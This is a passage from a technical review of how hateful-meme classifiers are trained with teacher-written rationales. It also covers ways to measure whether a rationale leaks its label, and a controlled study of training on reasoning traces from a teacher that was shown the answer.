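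Filtering is also more similar to showing the teacher the label than it looks. An idealised teacher writes a rationale with probability P(r | x), and the filter keeps it with probability P(y | x, r). By Bayes' rule, the kept rationales for a post follow P(r | x, y), the same distribution as if the teacher had been shown the label. The two methods differ in how many rationales each post gets. If the teacher gives the true label a 10% chance, only one rationale in ten is kept, so the hardest posts nearly disappear from the rationale training. Real models may depart from this equivalence, since an instruction to defend a known answer can change how a model writes.

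### ExplainHM: an argument for each verdict

In ExplainHM, Lin and colleagues train a small T5 model to predict each meme's label from the meme and two opposing arguments about it that a large model wrote.

To see why the symmetry matters, suppose the small judge received only the argument for the true label during training. It could classify every parking meme perfectly by checking whether the argument mentions sexism or affectionate teasing, without learning anything about the meme. At test time, nobody would know which argument to supply. When every meme comes with both arguments, the presence of an argument for "harmful" carries no information about the label. In symbols, with r₀ and r₁ as the two arguments,

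P(r₀, r₁ | x, y) = P(r₀, r₁ | x)

The arguments depend on the meme alone, so the large model can produce them the same way for new memes, and there is no train-test mismatch. The small judge can still learn from their quality. A strained case for "harmful" is legitimate evidence because it comes from the meme, not the label.

The large models defended some verdicts less well than others. Lin and colleagues note that when they prompted the model to defend a doubtful official label, it tended to produce vague claims that the meme "seems" harmful. In one published error, the picture shows a boy with cotton candy and the caption alludes to slavery. The official label is harmful, but the model prompted to argue that side missed the allusion and described the meme as harmless fun. In another, a meme demeans women as household appliances. The model argued that it was harmful, but mistakenly gave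 the reason that it makes light of domestic violence.

People can usually argue either that a meme is harmful or that it is harmless. In *Distinguishing Right from Wrong in Debates* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), annotators wrote two interpretations of each of 7,042 Chinese memes, one treating the meme as harmful and the other as harmless. Reviewers then rated how persuasive the interpretations were on a five-point scale.

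| Official label | Harmful interpretation | Harmless interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 4.79 | 3.92 |
| Harmless | 3.27 | 4.71 |

The interpretation that contradicts the label is less persuasive, but it still scores above the middle of the scale. Annotators rewrote any interpretation that a reviewer scored below 2.5, which put an artificial floor under these scores. If the reviewers knew the official labels, that could also have widened the gap between the two interpretations.

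### Did the two arguments help?

The large model also picks the more reasonable argument, which then goes first in the small judge's input. Lin and colleagues tested the small judge with different parts of this input, with these accuracies:

| Input to the small judge | Harm-C | Harm-P | Hateful Memes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meme only | 83.3 | 88.2 | 73.6 |
| Argument for "harmful" | 82.2 | 89.1 | 70.6 |
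| Argument for "harmless" | 85.3 | 88.8 | 72.6 |
| Preferred argument only | 85.6 | 89.4 | 73.4 |
| Both, in a fixed order | 85.6 | 88.4 | 71.4 |
| Both, preferred one first | 87.0 | 90.7 | 75.6 |

On Hateful Memes, only the full system beat the small judge that saw no arguments, by 10 memes out of 500. Showing the small judge both arguments in a fixed order made it worse by 11 memes. The whole gain therefore depends on the ordering, although the large model that chose the order was right only 57.0% of the time. Lin and colleagues suggest that the ordering helps the small judge concentrate on memes that the large model misjudged.

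Chance is another possible explanation. On Harm-P, putting the argument for "harmful" first for every meme raised accuracy from 88.4% to 90.2% without using any preference, about two memes short of the full system. Lin and colleagues say they averaged ten runs, but all the Hateful Memes accuracies above are multiples of 0.2 percentage points, the difference one meme makes in a single run on 500 memes. Averages of ten runs would rarely all be multiples of 0.2, so the table probably doesn't show how much the scores vary.

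The arguments may have helped people more. Ten evaluators classified 100 memes with 58.5% accuracy, then with 77.5% accuracy when they saw the same memes with both arguments. Each meme came with an argument for each label, so the arguments didn't simply give away the answer. But seeing the memes a second time could also have improved accuracy, and no comparison group saw them again without the arguments.

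ExplainHM shows the argument that matches the small judge's verdict as its explanation. That argument was part of the small judge's input, so it could have influenced the verdict, which was impossible in Mr.Harm. But the input also included the opposing argument, and the output doesn't show what the verdict was based on. When the verdict is wrong, the system still shows a fluent argument for it, which would happen for about 122 of the 500 test memes in Hateful Memes.

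Later systems have built on this approach. *ExplainHM++* (2025) adds retrieval to the debate. Xu and colleagues also list M2KE, a 2025 system in which several agents write rationales for a separate detector. They report its macro-F1 as 75.62 on Hateful Memes, almost the same as ExplainHM's 75.39, and 75.71 on MAMI. It is unclear from their description whether M2KE's agents see the true label, so these scores are not evidence for or against hiding it.

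### ExPO-HM: labels and a policy manual, then the student's own rationales

Mei and colleagues compared training their system, ExPO-HM, to training human moderators, who study a policy before they judge cases. ExPO-HM starts with a supervised warm-up whose prompts contain a short policy manual. The manual lists either types of attack, such as "Mocking: Belittling or making jokes about a group", or protected groups. The target answer is the meme's human-assigned category, or "Benign". For the parking meme, the answer would be "mocking" if the manual lists types of attack and "sex" if it lists groups.

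The warm-up therefore uses true labels that are more detailed than "hateful" or "not hateful", but no rationales. The student first writes rationales in the next stage, GRPO, which uses the label only for scoring, as in MemeReason. In the first half of training, the student must name the attack type or the group. In the second half, these questions alternate equally with the yes-or-no question.

Starting with finer categories should reduce lucky guesses, which are a problem for both GRPO and HARE's filter. A student that guesses "hateful" is often right and gets rewarded for whatever explanation it wrote first. It is less likely to guess correctly both that a meme is an attack and that the attack is dehumanizing.

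Mei and colleagues also tried other warm-ups before the same reinforcement learning. The table gives macro-F1 on Hateful Memes for the seven-billion-parameter (7B) Qwen2.5-VL student when it explains before classifying.

| Warm-up target | After warm-up | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9 | 73.3 |
| Yes or no | 74.1 | 73.5 |
| Human reasons from HatReD | 72.2 | 79.2 |
| Finer labels | 72.5 | 78.9 |
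| Finer labels with the policy manual | 74.3 | 81.1 |

The yes-or-no warm-up helped at first but had no lasting benefit. HatReD's reasons, whose writers knew that the memes were hateful, worked about as well as the finer labels without the manual. Both show the student which group a meme attacks and how, and this may matter more than whether the information comes as a sentence or a category. Mei and colleagues left the human reasons out of the final system because they differ from what the model would write itself.

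### Conditional decision entropy

GRPO needs a score for each output, and a program can't easily tell whether a rationale is good. Mei and colleagues use a substitute, conditional decision entropy (CDE), which measures how unsure the student is about its verdict after writing its explanation. For meme x, explanation e and possible verdicts d,

H(d | e, x) = −Σ_d π_θ(d | e, x) · log π_θ(d | e, x)

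where π_θ(d | e, x) is the probability that the student gives to verdict d. With logarithms to base 2 and two possible verdicts, the entropy is 0 when the student is certain and 1 when it is split evenly.

Suppose the student writes that the badly parked car turns the praise into mockery of women drivers, and then gives "yes" a probability of 99%. The entropy is

−(0.99 · log₂ 0.99 + 0.01 · log₂ 0.01) ≈ 0.08

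If it only describes the car and gives "yes" 60%, the entropy is 0.97.

The system turns this into a reward that depends on whether the verdict is right. For a right verdict, the reward is 0.2 up to an entropy of 0.1, and then falls steadily to 0 at an entropy of 0.5. For a wrong verdict, it is −0.05 up to 0.1, then climbs from 0 to 0.2 at 0.5. (The printed formulas apply the 0.2 weight twice, but the text gives 0.2 as the maximum.)

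| Probability of the chosen verdict | Entropy | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.08 | 0.20 | −0.05 |
| 95% | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 60% | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

A right verdict also earns an accuracy reward of 1, so the student can't gain by being wrong and unsure.

Mei and colleagues intended this reward to make the student confident only when it is likely to be right, but it appears to favour near-certainty over confidence that matches the student's chance of being right. A student with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.125 on average if it is 99% confident, and 0.06 if it is 60% confident.

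The trained student is confident even when it is wrong. On the Hateful Memes validation set, its average entropy was 0.019 for right verdicts and 0.048 for wrong ones, compared with 0.226 for wrong verdicts under plain GRPO. Mei and colleagues point to the gap between right and wrong verdicts, but an entropy of 0.048 corresponds to more than 99% confidence, so a moderator could not rely on low confidence to spot ExPO-HM's mistakes.

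Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, fell from 0.221 under plain GRPO to 0.160. Higher accuracy could explain much of this drop, since a classifier that is always 99% confident and right 83% of the time has an error of 0.16.

Low entropy is also weak evidence of good reasoning. An explanation that ends "so this meme is hateful" will make the verdict nearly certain even if the reasons before it are poor. Across 60 results from different systems and training runs, lower entropy was correlated with higher ratings from a language-model judge (a correlation of −0.78). This suggests that better systems tend to have lower entropy, but it doesn't show that entropy can identify the better of two explanations for the same meme.

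### Scores and human ratings

The table gives macro-F1 for the 7B student. The DPO row is for a student trained to prefer its own outputs with correct verdicts over those with incorrect ones.

| Training | Explains first | Hateful Memes | MAMI | PrideMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on labels | no | 75.0 | 78.1 | 75.6 |
| SFT on labels | yes | 74.5 | 72.8 | 68.3 |
| DPO | yes | 73.6 | 72.3 | 69.5 |
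| Plain GRPO | yes | 74.5 | 76.8 | 73.2 |
| ExPO-HM | yes | 81.1 | 82.3 | 78.7 |

ExPO-HM was the only explain-then-detect student to beat label-only training with immediate answers, and it did so on all three datasets. With the 3B student, it also scored higher on Hateful Memes, at 74.7 against 71.9 for label-only training and 63.4 for plain GRPO. Its lead over RA-HMD, the best direct classifier in the comparison, was smaller. RA-HMD, which comes from an overlapping group of researchers, adds retrieval of similar memes and scored 80.2 on Hateful Memes.

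Plain GRPO had the same computing budget, so longer training doesn't explain the difference. Adding the policy manual raised macro-F1 on Hateful Memes from 74.5 to 75.8, putting the finer categories first raised it to 78.4, and the entropy reward raised it to 81.1. These results show that a student can explain first without losing accuracy or relying on label-conditioned rationales. Such rationales would not necessarily have been worse, because the finer labels, the manual and the reward all differ from the standard recipe.

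Three crowdworkers judged each explanation while seeing the true label and a human-written reason. They found that the verdict followed from the explanation in 100% of ExPO-HM's outputs and 96% of plain GRPO's. Such consistency is easy to achieve when the student writes its verdict straight after its explanation. Average helpfulness rose from 1.6 to 2.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means "usable only with major edits".

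### What each approach costs

| | HARE | ExplainHM | ExPO-HM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of rationales | GPT-3.5 | LLaVA or ChatGPT | The student |
| Use of true labels | Filter and student's targets | Small judge's targets | Warm-up targets and rewards |
| Discarded data | Rationales with a wrong verdict | None | None |
| Computation | About $40 for the rationales | Two arguments and a preference for each meme | About 4 hours on eight H100 chips |

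HARE needs little computation after training because only the student is used then. ExplainHM's large model must also generate two arguments for every new meme, which would require a lot of computation on a platform that checks millions of them. ExPO-HM needs no second model after training, but it depends on more detailed human labels that many datasets lack.

ExPO-HM also loses training data in a less visible way. If every sampled output for a meme reaches the same verdict, they all get the same accuracy reward, so the label provides no basis for preferring one over another. The student therefore learns little from a meme it always gets wrong, much as in STaR's self-teaching loop. The entropy reward can still distinguish among the wrong outputs, but only by rewarding the less confident ones more.

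All three methods need some skill from the model that writes the rationales. HARE's teacher has to be right often enough that most of its correct answers aren't lucky guesses, and ExPO-HM's student has to find the right answer at least occasionally. ExplainHM can use a model that often picks the wrong verdict, as long as the model can produce the relevant arguments for each side. It failed to do this for the cotton candy meme, where neither argument mentioned the allusion that made the meme harmful.

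## Measuring how much a rationale gives away

Since 2020, researchers in language processing have developed several ways to measure how much a rationale reveals about its label. They have worked mostly on multiple-choice questions and sentence pairs, and applying their methods to memes takes some care.

### Predicting the label without the input

The basic test uses three classifiers that predict the same label, one from the input alone, one from the rationale alone, and one from both. The rationale-only classifier's accuracy shows how much of the label a reader could recover without the input. The difference in accuracy between the classifier that uses both and the input-only classifier shows what the rationale adds.

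Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, used this test to compare two ways of writing rationales. One T5 model wrote them from the input alone and was never trained on labels. Another predicted a label and then wrote a rationale for it. Neither saw the true label at test time. A third T5 model, trained on human rationales, then tried to predict the true label from the rationale alone. The table gives its accuracy on e-SNLI and on two versions of CoS-E, a crowdsourced set of explanations for CommonsenseQA.

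| Dataset | Human rationales | Written after a predicted label | Written without a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 97.7 | 90.5 | 89.1 |
| CoS-E, three options | 84.8 | 62.0 | 53.5 |
| CoS-E, five options | 68.6 | 53.2 | 45.5 |

Rationales written after a predicted label revealed more about the true label. Wiegreffe and colleagues count this as a merit, because an explanation should indicate the label it explains. Someone worried about leakage could see the same result as a warning, and the test can't show which interpretation is right.

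They also measured how adding rationales to the input changed accuracy. Human rationales raised it by 8 to 21 points, but machine-written ones lowered it in all six comparisons, by 0.9 to 12.8 points. On the three-option questions, for example, accuracy from the question alone works out to about 69%, while the better machine-written rationales pointed to the right answer only 62% of the time. The classifier had trained on human rationales, which support the true answer, so it probably relied too much on the machine-written ones. Student models that explain before answering face a similar train-test mismatch.

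### Leaking with and without information

A rationale can give away the answer and still teach the reader something. In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) sorted 1,221 CoS-E rationales by hand, according to whether each leaked the answer and whether it added background knowledge. They then tested T5 models trained with no rationales, with rationales for 5% of the training questions, or with rationales for all of them. At test time, every model received each question with its rationale.

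| Type of rationale | Number | Accuracy, trained with none | Trained with 5% | Trained with all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks, adds knowledge | 82 | 46.3 | 87.4 | 97.6 |
| Leaks, adds no knowledge | 547 | 46.8 | 89.0 | 96.3 |
| Doesn't leak, adds knowledge | 59 | 40.7 | 59.9 | 71.2 |
| Doesn't leak, adds no knowledge | 533 | 46.0 | 54.7 | 58.0 |

Once a rationale leaked the answer, background knowledge made almost no difference. Without a leak, it seems to have helped, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Sun and colleagues report a 47% relative improvement, from 40.7% to 59.9%, for the 59 informative rationales that don't leak. The model that scored 40.7% had never trained on rationales, and adding them to its input cut its overall accuracy from 57.0% to 46.1%. Part of the improvement therefore only makes up for that drop. The group is also so small that a single question changes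 the score by 1.7 points.

Better evidence comes from QuaRTz, a set of two-option questions with general statements of knowledge that should not reveal the answer. A model trained on every statement reached 81.5%, compared with 70.9% for a model that used only the questions.

The structure of an explanation can also leak the answer. ECQA, a more careful set of explanations for the CommonsenseQA questions, always discusses the correct option first. A model trained on 5% of these explanations scored 93.9% on test explanations with their sentences in the original order and 76.7% after Sun and colleagues shuffled the sentences. Meme rationales could leak the label in the same way if, for instance, only those for hateful memes named a target group.

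### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

An explanation makes a model "simulatable" if it helps an observer predict the model's output. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposes a score, LAS, that measures this benefit separately for explanations that leak the output and those that don't. The observer is a T5 model that predicts the explained model's output ŷ, which may be wrong, from the input x and the explanation e.

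For each example, the gain is

1[ŷ | x, e] − 1[ŷ | x]

where each term is 1 if the observer predicts ŷ correctly from the material after the bar, and 0 if not. An explanation counts as leaking if the observer can predict ŷ from e alone. LAS averages the gain within each group and then gives the two groups equal weight:

LAS = ½ · (average gain, leaking) + ½ · (average gain, non-leaking)

Suppose 80 of 100 rationales leak the label and raise accuracy by 0.30, while the other 20 do not and raise it by 0.05. The plain average is 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.25. The adjusted score gives the two groups equal weight regardless of their size, so it is (0.30 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.175.

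Hase and colleagues say that a leaking explanation isn't necessarily bad. They estimate that human explanations leak about 85% of the time on CoS-E and 97% on e-SNLI. One of their systems, much like ExplainHM, writes an explanation for every possible answer before a classifier chooses one. It scored 10.3 on CommonsenseQA, compared with 3.8 for a version that explains without a label and 14.7 for human explanations. Writing to support a given label therefore did not make the explanations less useful by this measure.

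The same study gives a reason to distrust human ratings. The observer tried to predict the label from the input, the explanation or both, and its success with the explanation alone best predicted crowdworkers' ratings. High ratings such as those for MemeXplain may therefore partly reflect how obvious the rationales make the label.

LAS works poorly for memes because they have only two labels. Even when a rationale reveals nothing, the observer guesses the right label about half the time, and LAS then counts the rationale as leaking. A clear rationale can count as non-leaking only if it seems to support the opposite label, so the non-leaking group would contain mostly vague or contradictory rationales. If 97% of the rationales for 2,000 test memes leaked, as on e-SNLI, the other 60 would determine half the score.

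### REV: comparing a rationale with an empty one

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, ask how much a rationale adds to a sentence that merely combines the input with the label. For a question about where to keep mushrooms fresh, this "vacuous" sentence is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." Call it b. Two evaluators, both T5 models, predict the label y, one from b alone and the other from b with the rationale r:

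REV = log g(y | r, b) − log g′(y | b)

The score is positive if the rationale makes the label more probable, zero if it adds nothing, and negative if it points elsewhere.

On ECQA, human rationales scored 0.79, and those from a T5 model that saw the true label scored 0.78. Rationales from a model that first predicted its own label scored 0.58, and those from a model that wrote the rationale first scored 0.56. Crowdworkers ranked the four kinds in the same order. This somewhat supports showing a teacher the label, at least if the aim is an informative explanation of that label.

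A high REV score isn't evidence that an explanation is correct, because REV doesn't test whether its facts or the label it supports are right. Chen and colleagues found that the reasoning of LaMDA, a Google model, had a higher average score than GPT-3's (0.99 versus 0.92), although LaMDA answered only 59% of the questions correctly and GPT-3 answered 77%.

With a fixed pair of labels, REV also can't rise much above zero, however good the rationale is. The vacuous sentence for the parking meme would state that the meme is hateful, so an evaluator might already give "hateful" a probability of 98%. If a good rationale raised this to 99%, REV would be log(0.99 / 0.98), or about 0.01. Even a perfect rationale would only bring REV to about 0.02. The mushroom sentence leaves more room for REV to rise because it contains the answer without marking which word it is.

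### RORA: training an evaluator to ignore the leak

Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, try to remove the leak before measuring what remains. Their method has three steps.

RORA first trains a classifier to predict the label from the rationale alone. The classifier is deliberately small and simple, so that it relies on giveaway words and can't use the rationale's reasoning. RORA then uses an attribution method to estimate how much each word contributes to the predictions, averaged over the dataset, and marks words above a threshold as leaking the label.

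Next, an editing model rewrites the marked words once for each possible label, but every copy keeps the true label. One copy of the parking rationale might keep "mockery" and another might have "teasing", but both are labelled "hateful", so those words no longer predict the label across the copies.

RORA then trains an evaluator on all the copies, with the loss

L = Σ_e (L_e + λ · ‖∂L_e / ∂w‖²)

Here L_e is the ordinary prediction loss on the copy edited for label e, and w is a multiplier on the evaluator's output, fixed at 1. The second term penalizes an evaluator whose output would need rescaling to do its best on one of the copies. This pushes it towards evidence that works equally well on every copy. A larger λ makes the penalty stronger. The final score compares this evaluator, Φ, with a baseline, Θ, that sees only the input:

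RORA = average of [log p_Φ(y | x, r) − log p_Θ(y | x)]

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several facts to answer. They compared human-written facts with texts made to leak the answer. "Plain gain" is the score without RORA's protection against leaks.

| Score | Facts | Facts plus answer | Question restated with answer | Answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
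| Plain gain | 0.121 | 0.673 | 0.505 | 0.673 |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| RORA, DeBERTa evaluator | 0.381 | 0.348 | 0.026 | 0.024 |

Without protection against leakage, the sentence "The answer is True" scores more than five times as high as the facts. Under RORA, it scores about a third as high as the facts, and almost zero when the evaluator is DeBERTa, a different language model. Adding the answer to the facts barely changes their RORA score. LAS is undefined for both texts that state the answer, because every example leaks and the non-leaking group is empty.

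RORA's scores also correlated better than REV's with people's judgments of individual rationales (0.36 against 0.05), though 0.36 is still modest. When λ rose above about 100, the evaluator began to ignore useful evidence too, and all the scores fell towards zero.

Leakage is harder to measure in meme rationales, where a word that gives away the label can also be the reason for it. In the parking rationale, "stereotype" does both, whereas a word like "True" in StrategyQA is separate from the facts that support it. RORA would probably mark "stereotype" as a leak and train its evaluator to ignore it, so a low score might mean only that RORA had removed the explanation.

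### Newer tests and their shortcuts

Some recent tests use a large language model as the observer, which introduces another shortcut. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (*Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, 2026) asked such models to predict a classifier's outputs on test examples balanced so that always giving the true label would score 0.5. With only the task description and class names, the observer still scored above 0.7 on several datasets, so it shared at least 40% of the classifier's errors. Explanations changed its predictions little, probably because it was mostly solving the task itself.

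Replacing the class names with tags such as "Class_0" blocks that shortcut but gives higher scores to explanations that leak the predicted class. Poché and colleagues added a baseline "explanation" that only names the predicted class, and it outscored every other concept-based method they tested. They recommend including such a baseline and testing more of the classifier's errors.

Another approach removes credit when a text states the answer. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) does this for reasoning traces on mathematics, science and law-school admission questions. Its leak detectors had F1 scores of only 0.70 to 0.82 against hand-labelled sentences, even though an answer such as "B" should be easier to spot than an implied judgment about a meme.

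*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) tests whether an explanation helps a judge model predict a model's behaviour on related questions, where a leaked answer is less useful. Hateful Memes would suit such a test because it includes benign confounders, so an observer could read the explanation for one meme and predict how the classifier would label the same caption with a different picture.

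### An audit for meme rationales

A classifier given only the rationale could score close to 100% whether the rationales are excellent, empty or false, because good reasons, such as HatReD's, also reveal the label.

A rationale-only classifier can score highly even when the writer of the rationales didn't know the true label. *READER* (Su, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector of AI-written text that explains its reasoning before giving a verdict. Its teacher, GPT-5, predicted the labels, and a filter kept only the rationales with correct predictions. A rationale-only classifier recovered the detector's verdicts with a score of 0.9997, and masking label words lowered the score to 0.9982.

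An audit of meme rationales therefore needs to combine several tests. It should have the same teacher model write rationales for the same memes with and without seeing the label, and test the classifiers on memes they did not train on.

A classifier that sees only the rationale should predict both the label the rationale supports and the true label. Suppose a teacher that hasn't seen the labels judges 74 of 100 memes correctly and always makes its verdict obvious. A perfect classifier would recover all 100 verdicts but only 74 true labels. With label-conditioned rationales, it would recover all 100 of both, even though the wording might be no more revealing. The audit also needs neutral descriptions of the memes as a baseline, because a rationale that quotes the caption gives the classifier evidence about the label even if it doesn't reveal the verdict.

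**Masking verdict words.** The auditor removes words such as "hateful", "mocks" and "harmless" and repeats the test. Jiang and colleagues found that models can work out from the grammar around a blank that it hides a "not", so replacing the words with alternatives that fit either label is safer. If accuracy drops sharply, a few verdict words accounted for most of it. If it stays high, the remaining text may contain either real reasons or subtler giveaways. The evidence may also be spread across the rationale. In *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?* (2026), a study of misinformation detection, only about 12.9% of correct rationales supported their verdict with four steps or fewer.

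**Swaps within a label.** Each meme gets a rationale from another meme with the same label, so the verdict is still right but the argument no longer fits the meme. The parking meme might get an explanation of an attack on a religion. If a classifier that reads both the meme and the rationale does equally well after the swap, it is using the rationale as a label. A harder version would swap only between memes that attack the same group. The auditor can also swap the training rationales and fine-tune a new student on them. If the student improves as much as it does with the original rationales, the gain did not come from the explanations of individual memes.

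To test flipped labels, the teacher also writes a rationale for the opposite of each true label, as in the control missing for Mr.Harm. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) offers a useful design, in which language models compare two summaries and explain their judgments with no labels, true labels, swapped labels or placebo labels. For memes, a placebo could be a meaningless tag such as "category B", which would show whether the mere presence of a label changes how the teacher writes.

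The auditor would then compare the rationales' claims about the picture. The teacher can legitimately interpret the same badly parked car as sexist mockery under one label and as affectionate teasing under the other, but it can't legitimately invent a woman at the wheel to support "hateful". Refusals are also informative. In Jiang and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5 once declined to explain a supplied answer because it judged the answer to be wrong.

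The swapped and flipped rationales are most useful together. Here are invented accuracies for two classifiers that each read the meme and a rationale. Each would score 75% from the meme alone.

| Rationale supplied | Classifier that copies the verdict | Classifier that checks the meme |
|---|---|---|
| The meme's own | 99 | 90 |
| Another meme's, same label | 99 | 78 |
| Written for the flipped label | 1 | 60 |

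A classifier trained only on label-conditioned rationales will tend towards the pattern in the middle column. ExplainHM blocks this shortcut by supplying an argument for each label. Repeating the tests with a classifier trained on rationales written without the label would show how much of the tendency comes from label conditioning.

### What meme studies have tested

Hee and Lee (2025) come closest to the first part of this audit. *Demystifying Hateful Content* presents IntMeme, a system whose classifier reads both a meme and a written interpretation of it. InstructBLIP and mPLUG-Owl write the interpretations without access to the true label. The table shows accuracy with each kind of input, averaged over five training runs. HarMeme is the COVID-19 collection called Harm-C above.

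| Input | Hateful Memes (500 memes) | MAMI | HarMeme |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP's interpretation only | 68.6 | 66.5 | 77.1 |
| mPLUG-Owl's interpretation only | 68.2 | 70.2 | 78.8 |
| Meme only | 70.3 | 71.7 | 81.6 |
| Meme and InstructBLIP's interpretation | 71.5 | 72.4 | 82.7 |
| Meme and mPLUG-Owl's interpretation | 71.5 | 72.3 | 81.9 |

On Hateful Memes, a classifier that never saw the meme came within about two points of one that did. No true label could have leaked into the interpretations, so this accuracy must come from the content they conveyed and the writers' own judgments. A rationale-only score for label-conditioned text should be compared with this kind of figure as well as the 50% expected from guessing. Adding the interpretations to the meme raised accuracy on Hateful Memes by only 1.2 points, while individual runs varied by about 1.5.

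Hee and Lee also used mismatched rationales in their human evaluation, where they included 15 memes with deliberately wrong interpretations to check that the raters were paying attention. Giving such mismatches to the classifier would have been close to the swap test.

ExPO-HM's entropy score leaves a similar gap, because Mei and colleagues always compute it with the meme as an input. They could also measure H(d | e), the entropy of the verdict given only the explanation. If the verdict were just as certain without the meme, the explanation alone would be enough to determine it.

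None of the meme studies discussed so far appears to have run the whole audit, but ExplainHM's paired arguments and the paired human interpretations from Wang, Lu and colleagues could be used for the flipped-label test.

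## A controlled comparison of answer-blind and answer-conditioned reasoning

A leakage audit can measure how much a rationale reveals about the answer, but not whether a student learns less from it. Testing that requires training two students that differ only in whether the teacher saw the answer. None of the meme studies above made this comparison, but Lee and colleagues did in July 2026, using mathematics problems whose final answers a program can check. The student whose teacher saw the answers did much worse in mathematics, but no worse on multiple-choice tests, which are more like meme classification.

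### The same problems with and without the answer

Lee and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model with eight billion parameters, as both teacher and student. The model wrote reasoning traces for the same problems under two prompts. The answer-blind prompt contained only the problem, while the answer-conditioned prompt added the correct answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it, much as a teacher model for hateful memes is given the label and asked to explain it.

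The model wrote two traces per problem under each prompt. Lee and colleagues kept the first trace in each pair that ended in the correct answer, and used only the 935 problems where both prompts produced one. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-8B on each prompt's traces with identical settings, then tested both copies on new problems without the answers. The scores below are averages of three training runs, and the differences were calculated before rounding.

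| Test | Answer-blind student | Answer-conditioned student | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 95.4 | 90.5 | 4.9 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 95.1 | 78.9 | 16.2 |
| Minerva (graduate-level science) | 48.7 | 38.5 | 10.2 |
| AIME 2024–2025 (olympiad problems) | 71.7 | 44.4 | 27.2 |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 68.3 | 58.8 | 9.5 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 72.8 | 63.6 | 9.2 |

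On MATH-500, the difference was between 15.6 and 16.6 points in every run. It was zero on the easiest of the benchmark's five levels and about 20 points on the two hardest. AIME has only 60 problems, but the difference there was also stable, at 26.7 to 28.3 points.

Qwen3-8B scored 95.2 on MATH-500 before this training. Compared with that baseline, training on the answer-blind traces brought no measurable improvement, and training on the answer-conditioned ones lowered the score. Every trace in both sets ended in the correct answer, so a filter like HARE's would have accepted them all. In *Detecting Answer-Driven Reasoning*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) raise a similar concern that AI tutors may fluently explain a correct answer without having derived it.

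For the programming benchmarks, the "answer" in the prompt was a reference solution, and a trace counted as correct if its code passed the tests. These results are less certain because the loss on MBPP+ ranged from 5.3 to 11.9 points across runs, and the loss on HumanEval+ was only 1.6 standard errors from zero.

Length does not explain the difference. The answer-conditioned traces were about 5,800 characters shorter on average, so Lee and colleagues cut each answer-blind trace to the length of its counterpart, keeping the correct answer at the end. A student trained on the shortened traces scored 95.0 on MATH-500. A similar control for programming gave the same result.

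However, the design leaves out the main benefit of showing the answer. The teacher could solve all 935 problems unaided, whereas meme researchers show the label largely because their teachers so often get it wrong.

A second experiment, modelled on STaR, comes closer to that situation. Lee and colleagues started with answer-blind traces for the problems Qwen3-8B had solved and added answer-conditioned traces for the ones it had failed. The additions made up 45.8% of the combined set and lowered the MATH-500 score from 95.2 to 91.2. With a weaker model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the score fell from 92.2 to 90.7.

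### Stating the answer too early

To find out what had gone wrong in the traces, Lee and colleagues measured how early each one states the answer. For a trace c, pos(c) is the position where the correct answer first appears, as a fraction of the trace's length. The answer-first rate of a set of traces C is the share that state it in the first fifth:

AFR(C) = (1 / |C|) · Σ_c 1[pos(c) < 0.2]

The bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. In a trace of 20,000 characters, an answer that first appears at character 3,000 has position 0.15 and counts as early, while one that first appears at character 12,000 has position 0.6 and does not.

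The answer-first rate was 26.6% for the answer-blind traces and 47.4% for the answer-conditioned ones. The answer-blind rate is well above zero because a model can solve an easy problem quickly, and a short answer such as "2" can appear by coincidence.

This habit partly carried over to the students. On MATH-500, where neither student saw the answers, the answer-conditioned student stated its final answer in the first fifth of its output 48.7% of the time, against 36.5% for the answer-blind student. The answer-conditioned student's outputs were longer, so their first fifth covers more text, which explains part of the gap. On problems that both students and the original model solved, the gap was 9.4 points when measured over the first fifth, but only 2.3 to 4.4 points when Lee and colleagues used a fixed number of characters instead.

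The answer-conditioned student had learned from shorter traces but wrote more, about 17,900 characters per problem compared with 13,900 for the answer-blind student. It never produced a usable answer on 7.4% of problems, compared with 0.4% for the answer-blind student. Lee and colleagues suggest that it had not learned how to work towards an answer it didn't know. Even on problems where both students gave an answer, the answer-conditioned student scored 9.5 points lower.

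It also stated its answer early in 74% of its wrong solutions but 45% of its right ones. An early guess may have worsened the reasoning that followed. *Preemptive Answer "Attacks" on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Xu, Qi and Xu, 2024) found that models reason significantly worse when they have an answer before they start.

Lee and colleagues then divided the 935 answer-conditioned traces into 438 that state the answer early and 497 that do not, and trained a separate student on each group. They also trained students on the answer-blind traces for the same two groups of problems, in case the problems themselves differed.

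| Group of traces | Answer-conditioned | Answer-blind, same problems |
|---|---|---|
| Answer stated early | 64.2 | 94.0 |
| Answer stated later | 86.2 | 94.8 |
| Answer stated early, with that line deleted | 88.8 | 94.0 |

Most of the harm came from the early traces, not from the problems. For the last row of the table, Lee and colleagues deleted the single line in which each early trace first states the answer, typically about 300 characters or 1.4% of the text. This recovered 24.6 of the 29.8 lost points, or 83%. The table shows one training run, in which the students in the first two rows were 22.0 points apart. In two other runs, the gap was 13.2 and 18.0 points.

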